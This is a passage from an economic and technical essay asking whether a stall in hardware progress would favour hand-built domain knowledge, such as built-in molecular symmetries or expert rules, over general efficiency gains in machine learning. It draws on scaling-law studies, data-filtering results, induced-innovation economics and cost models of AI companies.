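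A built-in symmetry is harder to engineer but much shorter to state. For example, the energy of a water molecule doesn't depend on which way the molecule faces. A network that reads the atoms' coordinates gets different numbers each time the molecule turns, and has to learn from examples that those numbers describe the same molecule. If engineers give it only the distances and angles between atoms, the input stays the same when the molecule turns.

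The forces on the atoms are harder, because they have a direction and must turn with the molecule. A function *f* is *equivariant* if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way, so that *f*(*gx*) = *g f*(*x*) for every rotation *g*. Making a whole network equivariant takes specialised mathematics, and the resulting operations often run inefficiently on chips, but nobody has to redo the work for each new molecule.

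Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, estimated how much work such knowledge saves by calculating how many altered copies of each training example a network would need to learn a symmetry from data. The atoms that matter most to a given atom lie within about 4 ångströms of it, and the energy changes noticeably over about 0.1 ångström. Covering a sphere of that radius at that resolution takes 4π × 4² / 0.1², or roughly 20,000 rotated copies, which is feasible with a large dataset. Learning mirror symmetry takes only two copies. But reordering the list of atoms also leaves the energy unchanged, and 30 neighbouring atoms have 30! possible orders, about 2.7 × 10³². No amount of hardware progress would make this symmetry worth learning from examples, so nearly everyone builds it in.

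### Counting the whole cost

Sutton's essay compares methods by what they eventually achieve. In *A Better Lesson*, a reply published a week later in 2019, Brooks wanted to compare them by the data and computation they need. Training sets could contain billions of examples of something a person learns from a handful. Many networks needed more computation than even large university departments could afford, so only very large companies could train them. Convolution builds in the knowledge that objects can appear anywhere in a picture, and Brooks thought that making a network learn this instead would make training many orders of magnitude more expensive.

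Brooks also doubted that better chips would solve the problem. Some computer architects were reporting that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty. Since about 2006, shrinking transistors had no longer kept power consumption down, so faster machines used more electricity. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain runs on 20. Brooks concluded that researchers have to consider "the total cost of any solution", including the human ingenuity it requires.

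The slowdown hasn't reached AI chips so far. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* found growth of 36% a year in 16-bit arithmetic, compared with 3.5% a year for a doubling every 20 years. Energy efficiency has doubled about every two years, according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did at its launch in 2016. Some of this progress came from designing chips for AI work. The same Nvidia chips now run models for language, images and molecules, although Brooks expected that approach to require new hardware for every new problem.

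The argument about cost doesn't depend on when the slowdown comes, though. Suppose a task takes a general learner an amount of computation *C* at a price *p*, and experts who charge *E* can cut the computation by a factor of *k*. Hiring them pays if

*E* < *pC*(1 − 1/*k*).

Suppose a computation costs $10 million, and experts could cut that tenfold by building in their knowledge. They are worth hiring for anything under $9 million. If hardware price-performance grows 49% a year, the same computation will cost about $1.4 million in five years, and the experts will then be worth hiring only for less than $1.2 million. If hardware stalls completely and algorithms don't improve either, they will still be worth up to $9 million.

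### How long a lead lasts

The same reasoning shows how long a hand-built system could stay ahead. If the general learner's budget is fixed and each dollar of it achieves a fraction *g* more every year, the learner makes up a *k*-fold lead in

*t* = ln *k* / ln(1 + *g*) years.

If algorithms don't improve, a tenfold lead that lasts about six years at hardware's recent pace would last about 47 years if hardware improved 5% a year, and about 66 years if it doubled every 20 years, the rate Brooks mentioned.

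Computers with unusual designs have also lost their leads quickly. Brooks's *The End of Moore's Law* describes several machines that broke with the standard design, including the Lisp Machine and the Connection Machine, which grew out of MIT's AI laboratory, and those of Japan's fifth generation project, which experimented with logical inference. All of them failed because ordinary computers soon became fast enough to overtake them and imitate their new ideas in software. These projects bet on unusual hardware rather than expert knowledge, but improvements in ordinary computers could erase either kind of lead. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that the methods behind AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, would have lost badly to Deep Blue if someone had tried them in 1997.

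However, *g* also includes better algorithms. *The Price of Progress* estimates a threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models, which can serve as a fast case. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found much slower progress in training small models. The improvements it tested, from 2012 to 2023, raised efficiency less than tenfold, and it estimated that all improvements together raised it less than a hundredfold. Over 11 years, those limits equal yearly gains of 23% and 52%, so 30% is a reasonable slow case.

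The table shows how long a tenfold lead would last against a general learner with a fixed budget.

| Growth in hardware price-performance | Algorithms stand still | Algorithms improve 30% a year | Algorithms improve threefold a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49% a year | 5.8 years | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 5% a year | 47 years | 7.4 years | 2.0 years |
| None | no limit | 8.8 years | 2.1 years |

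If algorithms improve threefold a year, a complete stall extends the lead by only about seven months, which would hardly change anyone's plans. If they improve 30% a year, a complete stall extends it from three and a half years to almost nine, which is long enough to justify a serious engineering project. Whether a stall would reward built-in knowledge therefore depends mostly on how fast algorithms would improve during it, and much less on whether hardware still improves 5% a year or stops improving altogether.

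Defenders of built-in knowledge can reasonably object that the table assumes the hand-built system doesn't improve. Engineers can also put domain knowledge into a general learner, which then benefits from quantization and faster kernels like any other. If the knowledge cuts the necessary computation tenfold at every scale, the informed learner stays ahead of an uninformed one however fast algorithms improve. But the size of the reduction may vary with the compute budget.

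### What symmetry is worth at different scales

Several groups have measured how the saving from built-in symmetry changes with scale. A network's error *L* usually falls with training computation *C* according to a power law:

*L* = *F* × *C*^(−*γ*).

Built-in knowledge can lower the constant *F*, which reduces the error by the same proportion at every compute budget. Or it can raise the exponent *γ*, so that each increase in computation brings a larger improvement.

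Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested this on simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. The network sees a scene at two moments and predicts where every corner of every object will be at the next. The team trained an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, and an equivariant one that resembled it as closely as possible. With budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, the best results followed these curves:

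ordinary: *L* = 1.03 / *C*^0.268

equivariant: *L* = 0.14 / *C*^0.236

The uncertainty ranges of the two exponents overlap, so building in symmetry may have changed only the constant factor. The equivariant network's error was about half the ordinary network's throughout. With an exponent of about 0.25, halving the error takes about 16 (2⁴) times as much computation, so a tenfold lead from built-in knowledge is realistic, at least in theory.

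In practice the lead could be much smaller. Brehmer and colleagues measured compute by counting operations, but their equivariant network used its chips inefficiently. Two models with the same count could differ up to tenfold in training time. The ordinary network also needed no more data than the equivariant one if it trained for thousands of passes on randomly rotated and shifted copies. It also had some physics built in, because the team designed both networks to keep objects rigid, which improved their predictions substantially.

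Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found a much larger effect in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. A neural force field predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one, replacing slow quantum-mechanical calculations. The researchers trained four kinds of network for this task on up to 34 million examples, using each example once. The last column of the table below follows from their exponents.

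| Network | Geometry built in | Exponent *γ* | Increase in computation that halves the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain message-passing network | No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | about 130-fold |
| EGNN | Vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 55-fold |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15-fold |
| eSEN | More detailed geometric quantities that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 5.6-fold |

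The exponents also rose with the amount of built-in geometry when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time on identical chips instead of counting operations. Teaching symmetry to the plain network didn't work as well as building it in. When they added a penalty for wrong answers on five rotated copies of each example, training took six times as much computation but the exponent stayed the same.

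Symmetry alone can't explain these results, because EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all build in rotational symmetry and their exponents still range from 0.17 to 0.40. These models differ in how much geometric detail they use, among other things. The plain network may also have been a weak baseline. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh didn't include ordinary transformers, because training them at larger sizes was unstable, and they limited every model to a size that fits on one chip with 40 GB of memory.

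Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, did get an ordinary transformer to work on molecules. With a billion weights and no physics built into its design, it predicted energies and forces about as well as a physics-based network given the same training data and computation. It also learned to attend less to distant atoms, and in its early layers attention fell away at 6 to 12 ångströms, about where engineers usually set the cutoff by hand.

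Bigi and colleagues dropped rotational symmetry from a network with 730 million weights and trained it on three large databases of materials. On a standard test of finding stable materials, it scored 0.924 out of 1, compared with 0.925 for eSEN. A smaller version trained on molecules had lower errors than eSEN in most tests. It took three times as many passes through the data as eSEN, but each pass required less computation, and the total was probably similar. Both networks still treated the order of the atoms as irrelevant.

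Built-in symmetry is still competitive, though. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports leading speeds and excellent accuracy from equivariant networks, which have symmetry built in, even on extremely large datasets, where needing less data should matter least. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) calls the choice between building symmetry in and learning it "still an ongoing debate".

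These results give little support to the idea that a stall in particular would favor built-in knowledge. If symmetry raises the exponent, its advantage grows with the computing budget, and a stall would slow that growth. If symmetry only lowers the constant, it saves the same proportion of computation with or without a stall. Either finding would count against Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge loses in the long run. But for a stall to favor knowledge that would otherwise become useless, that knowledge has to help at small budgets and stop helping at large ones.

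### Choosing what a model reads

Mohri and colleagues found this pattern when they studied how people select text for language models. They filtered a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, in five ways. The loosest filter used only the stop-word rule described above, and the strictest, a pipeline called DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models with 15 million to a billion weights on each filtered version for different lengths of time, and measured the error on three collections of cleaner text.

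The unfiltered text gave the worst results when computation was limited but the best at the largest amount tested. The smallest model seemed unlikely ever to do better on unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions, but larger models eventually did better on it than on any of them. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has room to learn from poor text without disturbing what it learns from good text. Even pages with their words shuffled helped large models, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

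The more text there was, the more passes a model needed before training on unfiltered text beat training on filtered text. A model with a billion weights needed about one pass through 670 million tokens of unfiltered text to beat one trained on a standard filtered version, three passes through 2 billion tokens, and ten through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extend the trend to all 240 trillion tokens in their copy of Common Crawl and estimate that filtering would stop helping at about 10³⁰ FLOP. This is a bold extrapolation, since that copy is 24,000 times as large as their largest sample.

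They put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 2,000 times less. On a fixed budget, closing that gap would take 19 years if hardware improved 49% a year and 156 years if it improved 5% a year. Developers could close it sooner by spending more. Mohri and colleagues cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, but that is only a tenth of the compute needed. So if computation stopped growing, selecting data would remain worthwhile for a very long time. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also treats the result as evidence that some improvements found at small scale bring little or no gain in the largest training runs.

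However, filtering only loosely resembles Deep Blue's features. The stop-word rule contains some knowledge of English, but it helps a model learn about law as much as about chess, and DCLM-Baseline partly relies on a trained classifier to judge quality. The result is good evidence that human judgment about training data would keep its value in a stall, but weaker evidence for systems in which experts write down what they know about a subject.

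### One domain at a time

A more basic problem with such systems is that their knowledge covers a single domain. Deep Blue's features were useless for Go. AlphaZero later learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules of each game, and its successor MuZero added 57 Atari games. Neither system used hand-designed features. If tax questions account for 2% of a company's computing bill, experts who make the answers ten times cheaper save the company 1.8%. A general method that gets 30% more out of each unit of computation saves 23%, and the company doesn't need tax experts to use it.

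Tax law also changes every year. Someone has to find the outdated rules, correct them and check what else depended on them, so the experts' fee *E* becomes a yearly bill. A stall makes this worse in one respect, because a system that stays ahead for 47 years has to be maintained throughout. Even in chess, where the rules hardly change, the experts behind Deep Blue kept adding features as earlier versions lost.

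Physical symmetries don't need this upkeep. Lattice field theory simulates subatomic particles on a grid, and Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer calling some of its problems nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning unless researchers build in the symmetries. In the same exchange, Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to express mathematically. Much of what doctors and tax lawyers know is hard to express that way, and writing it down would take far longer than stating that a rotated molecule is still the same molecule.

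## The case that a stall would reward cheaper general learners

A faster kernel saves an AI company computation on every question, while tax experts can save it computation only on tax questions. Supporters of efficiency engineering think these broader savings would make efficiency work more valuable than adding expert knowledge during a stall.

### What breadth is worth

The yearly saving from an engineering project is

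*saving* = *f* × *w* × *B* − *E*.

Here *f* is the fraction by which the project cuts the cost of the work it affects, *w* is that work's share of the computing bill, *B* is the total bill and *E* is the yearly cost of the engineering.

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computation at close to $40 billion a year as of late 2026. A general improvement that cut this by 10% would save $4 billion a year, before engineering costs. Suppose instead that one domain accounts for 0.5% of the spending, and experts build a system that does the same work for a tenth of the cost. That would save 0.90 × 0.005 × $40 billion, or $180 million a year, before engineering costs.

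Anthropic should still want the expert system if it costs less than $180 million a year. It could also have both savings, since the expert system would be worth $162 million even after the general improvement. But matching the general improvement would take 22 such systems, each with its own experts and upkeep.

Leaving engineering costs aside, the domain system saves more when its share of the workload exceeds the general saving divided by the domain saving, which in this example is 0.10/0.90, or 11%. This threshold depends much more on the size of the general saving than on engineering costs, since an extra $100 million a year for experts raises it by only 0.3 percentage points for a company this large.

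| General saving | Share needed if the domain system removes 50% of the cost | Share needed if it removes 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 4% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 20% | 11% |
| 30% | 60% | 33% |

If engineers ran out of large general savings, much smaller domains would become competitive.

Few domains are likely to make up 11% of Anthropic's bill, partly because much of the bill is not for answering users. Epoch AI, drawing on reporting by The Information, estimates that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on computation for research and training and $2.7 billion on inference (running finished models). If that split still holds, and the domain system makes only inference cheaper, the domain has to account for 28% of inference to beat a 10% saving on everything.

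Coding is the most likely candidate. DeLong describes Anthropic's business as anchored in coding, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) credits coding and agentic tasks with raising the company's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Revenue is only a rough guide to computation, but if coding took half of all inference, it would make up about 20% of the bill, and built-in knowledge would have to halve its cost to match the general saving. Programmers have already put a lot of knowledge into compilers and type checkers, which coding agents run as tools. Halving the model's own computation would probably require writing down how programmers decide what to build and where to look for a bug. Programs also deal with subjects as different as tax and chess, so coding is a much broader domain than either.

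The threshold is easier to reach outside the frontier labs. The title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* indicates that other organisations use most of the world's AI computing power. A weather service or a company that simulates molecules may spend nearly all its computing budget on that one task. For such organisations *w* is close to 1, and a system that removes 90% of the task's cost saves nine times as much as a 10% general saving. So the breadth argument, though strong for a company that sells one model for every purpose, is weak for an organisation with a single job.

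A stall would make both kinds of saving more valuable without changing their ratio. Suppose Anthropic's workload stayed the same for five years. The work would cost about $105 billion if hardware price-performance rose 49% a year, and $200 billion in a complete stall. The stall would therefore raise the value of the general saving from $10.5 billion to $20 billion, and the value of the domain system's saving from $470 million to $900 million. If the domain system cost $600 million over the five years, it would lose money while hardware improved but make money in a stall. This supports the idea that a stall would bring some hand-built systems back, but the general improvement would still save 22 times as much as the domain system.

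### What economists expect when an input becomes expensive

In *The Theory of Wages*, Hicks (1932) tried to explain why so many inventions save labour and so few save capital. He thought that a change in relative prices is itself a "spur to invention", particularly invention that uses less of whatever has become relatively expensive. Economists call this *induced innovation*. In Europe, capital had grown faster than the supply of labour for centuries, which gave inventors a reason to economise on workers. *Factor prices and induced technical change in the industrial revolution* supports the theory with British data from 1700 to 1914, when adopting labour-saving technology was a major response to changes in relative prices.

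The theory implies that people would put more effort into saving computation during a stall than if chips kept getting cheaper. The incentive might be weaker than the ones Hicks had in mind, because a stall stops computation from getting cheaper but need not make it more expensive. The theory also doesn't predict which kind of compute-saving work people would choose, since a programmer optimizing kernels and a chess expert writing features for Deep Blue both use human effort to save computation.

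Hicks's distinction between two kinds of induced invention helps the case for built-in knowledge. Some are profitable only at the new prices, while others would have been profitable at the old prices too, if anyone had thought of them. Quantization is profitable even while chips are improving quickly. Many expert-built systems aren't, because cheaper computation soon offsets their advantage. A stall would change the prospects of these systems most, even if they remained the smaller business.

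Later economists asked which techniques inventors choose to improve. Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, traces this question to a 1969 paper by Atkinson and Stiglitz, who pointed out that an improvement often helps only the technique in use and others close to it. If people improve techniques mainly by using them, whatever is in widespread use when a stall begins will keep getting better, and general learners are in widespread use now. But Acemoglu finds learning by doing unsatisfactory as an explanation on its own, because so much innovation comes from deliberate research.

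In Acemoglu's own theory, inventors go where they expect to profit, and two forces pull on them. *Directed Technical Change* calls these the price effect, which draws invention towards scarce inputs, and the market size effect, which draws it towards abundant ones. Which is stronger depends on how easily one input can replace the other. Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, gives a version of the model in which a new machine design is worth

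*V* = *βp*^(1/*α*) *Z* / *r*.

*Z* is the amount of raw material that goes with such machines, *p* is the price of the goods they make, *r* is the interest rate, and *α* and *β* are constants. Doubling *Z* doubles the value of the design as long as *p* doesn't change. This is essentially the breadth argument, with raw material in place of workload.

Hanlon tested the theory on British cotton mills during the American Civil War. In 1860 Britain got 77% of its cotton from the United States, 17% from India and about 3% each from Brazil and Egypt. A naval blockade then cut off most of the American supply, and the industry's output fell by as much as half. Indian cotton was the main alternative, but it was hard to clean and prepare for spinning. Patents for the three types of machine that dealt with these problems rose sharply and peaked three years into the war. Hanlon estimates that the waste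 from spinning Indian cotton fell by 19 to 30% between 1862 and 1868. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but people at the time thought these supplies were too small to justify much new invention.

Inventors neglected Brazilian and Egyptian cotton and worked on Indian cotton, the substitute with the largest market, which fits the breadth argument well. But they responded to the shortage by improving a substitute for American cotton, and human expertise is a possible substitute for computation. Expertise in tax law or chess looks more like Brazilian cotton, since each has a small market. A tool that let experts in any field put their knowledge into a system cheaply would have a market more like Indian cotton's, and the theory doesn't rule out a surge of work on such tools.

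### Small models that overtake large ones

General methods that need less computing power can win only if researchers keep finding them. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) lists many cases in which better methods made up for a smaller network. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B. On a public leaderboard for open models, the average daily best score by a model with at most 13 billion weights rose from 39% to 77% in two years.

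These comparisons of model size exaggerate the saving in training computation, because a small model can train on more tokens. Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion. Falcon has more than 22 times as many weights, but at roughly six operations per weight per token, its training used only about five times as much computation.

Hooker says the bitter lesson can't explain such results. That is true if the lesson is that bigger models always win, but Sutton claimed that general methods beat human knowledge of a domain, and all four models are general learners. The improvements Hooker credits include cleaner data, training models to follow instructions, distillation, step-by-step reasoning and letting models look things up. None of these requires writing down the rules of a particular subject. Hooker's evidence therefore counts against relying on size, but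 it doesn't support hand-built systems.

The same goes for where Hooker expects progress to come from next. The later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* names extra computation while a model is answering, synthetic data that developers can adjust as they go, and better interfaces between people and AI. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, says leading labs now give their models classical software such as Python interpreters, and takes this as a hint that brute-force scaling may be ending. People wrote those interpreters by hand, but an interpreter is a general tool, because the same one can add up a tax bill or analyse a chess game.

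Hooker's pattern has continued in 2026. *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open-weights MoE performers* reports that a smaller model in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family beat an open OpenAI model ten times its size. In *Birds Don't Fly Like Planes, Neither Does AI*, Tunguz notes that Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a laptop, scored 52 on an intelligence index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, one point more than GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion weights.

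Small models still store fewer facts. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Qwen3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B reached the same score tiers as versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, but did much worse on its test of factual knowledge. They scored −42 and −45, against −10 for GPT-5 at medium effort and −30 for Qwen3.5's own 397-billion-weight version. Tunguz suggests that small models make up for missing facts by reasoning for longer, which uses up some of the computation their size saves.

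Size is also a poor measure of how much computation a model needs to run, now that many large models are sparse. The 397-billion-weight Qwen3.5 uses only 17 billion weights for each token, while the 27-billion-weight model in the same family uses all of its weights. The smaller model therefore does more arithmetic per token, though it needs far less memory.

The best models at any given time are still mostly large. Kimi K3 was by far the largest open-weight model when Moonshot announced it in July 2026 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). On Moonshot's own benchmarks, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 in 30 of 35 tests and the stronger Claude Fable 5 in 12. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a single gaming chip matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The true lag could be longer, because developers may tune small models to particular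 tests.

Labs usually apply better methods to their large models too, so models have mostly gained from better methods and larger budgets at the same time. Hooker's cases show that a model of fixed size can improve enormously, which is encouraging if hardware stalls. But some of the small models learned from larger teacher models, so they might improve more slowly if a stall slowed the growth of those teachers.

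### When rivals copy the saving

A company might prefer domain knowledge because it may be able to keep that knowledge, such as what its experts know about tax law, to itself. Rivals can copy a faster kernel or a better number format, and competition then passes the saving on to customers. The savings formula doesn't account for this difference.

An AI company might neglect a valuable general improvement because it couldn't keep enough of the value. Acemoglu models a similar problem, in which poor countries copy rich countries' technology for free. Inventors earn nothing from the copies, so they design everything for the skilled workers of rich countries, even though other designs would suit poor countries better.

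Some evidence suggests that advantages in AI spread quickly. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, which it reads as a sign of both large efficiency gains and a more competitive market.

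But the general saving is so large that even a short head start is valuable. If rivals took four months to copy the 10% improvement, Anthropic would have saved $1.3 billion by then. The $180 million domain system would need more than seven years to save as much. The four-month figure measures how far apart the models' abilities are, so it is only a rough guide to how fast an engineering method spreads. But even if rivals copied the improvement within a month, the domain system would need almost two years to match that saving.

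Copying also gives every company a reason to keep up. Once its rivals have the improvement, a company without it pays $4 billion a year more than it needs to. Domain knowledge can be hard to keep private, too. Physicists publish the symmetries that molecular networks rely on, and competitors can hire their own tax lawyers.

### When cheaper AI means more AI

Cheaper computation may not lower the computing bill. In the 19th century, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because steam power became worth using in more places. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) applies this "Jevons paradox" to AI, where better chips and software are cutting costs but use is growing so fast that total spending keeps rising. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing bill is growing about fourfold a year. In *Hype, Sustainability, and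 the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) argue that AI's demand for computation is growing faster than its performance despite the efficiency gains, and that this is unsustainable.

If the aim is to use less electricity, the extra use that follows a price cut is a serious objection to relying on efficiency. It matters much less to the question of which work is more valuable, because customers presumably benefit from the extra use. Suppose customers respond to a 1% price cut by using about 1.5% more AI, and a 10% saving reaches them in full. They use 17% more, and the bill rises from $40 billion to about $42 billion instead of falling to $36 billion. Customers gain about $4.3 billion, slightly more than the $4 billion they would have saved had their use stayed the same, because the gain includes the value of the extra use.

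A similar calculation makes the domain system look considerably better. If demand kept responding to price at the same rate, work that became ten times cheaper would grow about 32-fold. A domain that started at 0.5% of the bill would then gain customers about $865 million, nearly five times the simple saving, and the share of the bill it needed to match the general improvement would fall from 11% to 2.5%. Many more domains might pass that threshold, especially those where useful work is now too expensive to do, such as screening millions of possible drugs.

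Demand probably doesn't respond so strongly across a tenfold fall in price. Nobody can infer the response from rising spending alone, because models have also become more capable, which would have increased their use even at constant prices. If each 1% price cut raised use by only about 0.5%, customers would gain about $270 million from the domain system. That is still more than the simple saving of $180 million, but the threshold would be about 7.5% of the bill.

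## The case that the two kinds of engineering cannot be separated

Comparing tax experts with faster kernels assumes that anyone can tell the two kinds of engineering apart, which Brooks doubted. In his reply to Sutton, he argued that people who build learning systems still supply the ingenuity, only in a different place and form. He called it "sleight of hand" to claim that AI succeeds without them. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask which kind a hardware stall would reward.

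### Where the ingenuity goes

Brooks's examples give very different results on the swap test, which is whether work done for one task would save computation on an unrelated one. Convolution's result is mixed because its assumptions suit only some other tasks.

Labelled data fails the test of whether work on one task helps with others. Brooks described a driving network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. A network receives only the colours that the camera records, which have a complicated relationship to the real ones. Engineers could program a stage that recovers the real colours, or they could label many more photographs and hope that the network learns to correct for the difference. Brooks thought that the labelling builds in just as much knowledge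 as the programming. The test supports this, because labels on road signs are useless for translating sentences, whereas the hand-programmed colour stage could help with almost any task that involves a colour camera.

This example is weaker for language models because they learn mostly from text that nobody labelled. But people still write and grade examples for the later stages of training.

Architecture design now mostly counts as general engineering, though it might not have in 2019, when Brooks wrote that most problems needed a person to design a specific network. Since then researchers have used the transformer for text, molecules and colliding objects. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) reports that small models still train more easily when their architecture suits the domain, but leaves open whether the benefit disappears in larger ones. If it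 does, a hardware stall would keep domain knowledge useful in architecture design for longer.

Brooks also expected chip designers to save power by tying each chip to one network. The startup Taalas has gone further, building the weights of a single trained language model, Llama 3.1 8B, into the circuitry of its HC1 chip. The chip doesn't have to fetch the weights from memory, and it generates about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. To match that speed, a chip that read 8 billion weights from memory at 3 bits each would have to move 51 terabytes a second, about 17 times what memory running at 3 terabytes a second can supply.

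CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) gives the company's own figures of 73 times the speed of an Nvidia H200 at a tenth of the power. That implies about 230 tokens a second for the H200, which looks like its speed for a single user. The H200 would produce far more in total with a large batch of requests.

The HC1 can run only Llama-3.1 8B, although CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) reports that it accepts small sets of extra weights for fine-tuning. This kind of chip still passes the test, because it isn't limited to one domain and the design work carries over to new models. Llama can answer questions about both tax and chess. CBINEWS reports that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change for a new model, and that Taalas can get a new design into production in about two months.

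Its main drawback is that the model becomes outdated. Llama 3.1 8B was already 19 months old when Taalas announced the chip. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, quotes the company as saying it quantized the model aggressively, to a mix of 3 and 6 bits, which probably reduced its quality somewhat.

Brooks is right that people are involved in all of this, but the value of their ingenuity depends on where they apply it. An hour spent improving the transformer can help with everything people use it for, whereas labelling road signs helps only with road signs.

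### Specialised systems without specialists

A system built for one task doesn't have to contain much human knowledge of that task, as the protein-folding example in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* suggested. The paper accepts the bitter lesson but argues that a system with limited resources will fold proteins better if it doesn't also have to fold laundry. When a network learns several tasks at once, the tasks can compete for its capacity and pull its weights in conflicting directions.

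The paper also cites the no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. This is weak support, because the theorem gives equal weight to all conceivable problems, while real ones have a lot in common. The paper's main example, AlphaFold, isn't clear-cut either, because its designers made architectural choices specifically for protein folding.

*Learn from Weaknesses* (Kim, Kim and Hwang, 2026) is a cleaner case. It studies small models that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. For each application, such as a spreadsheet or a mail program, a person sets up a few starting tasks, which takes less than an hour. The small model and a larger teacher model then attempt the same tasks, and a program checks which attempts succeeded. The tasks that only the teacher completed go into a report on the small model's weaknesses.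 Another model uses the report and some screenshots to write new tasks, and the cycle repeats.

The training program then replays each of the teacher's successful runs and compares the small model's choice of action with the teacher's at every step. Where they differ, it trains the small model to prefer the teacher's action. If the small model chose the wrong kind of action, the training also corrects its description of the intended action. If it chose the right kind but clicked in the wrong place, the training corrects only the click. This produces a small set of extra weights for each application, which users can switch on when needed.

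EvoCUA-8B's average success rate across eight applications rose from 50.7% to 62.2%, close to the 63.8% of its teacher, which has four times as many weights. The small model beat the teacher in three of the eight. OpenCUA-7B improved from 37.7% to 48.7%. Larger general models still did much better, with Kimi K2.6 at 79.5%.

Much of the useful information was about the student model, not the application. In the spreadsheet program, EvoCUA-8B went from 28% to 41% when it trained on tasks chosen for its own weaknesses. Tasks chosen for OpenCUA-7B's weaknesses raised it to 39%, but those chosen for a third model's lowered it to 23%. On four of the applications, the method averaged 55.2%, compared with 47.9% for training on a large collection of runs that people had checked.

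Nobody had to write down how a spreadsheet works. The extra weights for the spreadsheet are useless in the mail program, but Kim and colleagues could reuse the whole procedure there. The procedure needs a teacher that is reliable in the application and a student that already knows how to use a computer, so it adapts general abilities and can't replace them.

### When a general model writes the rules

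The distinction is hardest to apply when a general model writes a program for one domain. The program may be as narrow as Deep Blue's chess features, but no expert wrote it.

Planning software is a good test because people have designed rules for it for decades. A planner searches for a series of actions that reaches a goal, such as moving blocks one at a time until they form the right stacks. To avoid trying every possible series, it uses a *heuristic*, a formula that estimates how far each position is from the goal. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked language models to write a heuristic for each of eight domains. A model wrote 25 candidates per domain, and the researchers kept the one that did best on practice tasks.

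For the blocks, the chosen heuristic adds 1 for each misplaced block and 2 for every block on top of it, so a misplaced block under three others adds 7. The planner solved 373 of 720 new tasks with heuristics that the model DeepSeek R1 wrote, and 243 with FF, a standard heuristic that works in any domain. The model calls cost 77 cents per domain. The results were uneven, and in the Floortile domain the planner solved 4 tasks with the model's heuristic and 10 with FF. People also contributed to the prompt, which contained heuristics for two other domains and a list of common mistakes, but they used the same examples and list every time.

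A program can even replace the model that would otherwise do the task. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write complete programs to play 16 one-player games and revise each program about 89 times on average, using feedback from the game. The programs earned an average reward of 0.870 out of 1, compared with 0.844 for the much larger GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. However, GPT-5.2 did better in five games and the programs in only three. Running the programs cost almost nothing, while testing GPT-5.2 cost about $640.

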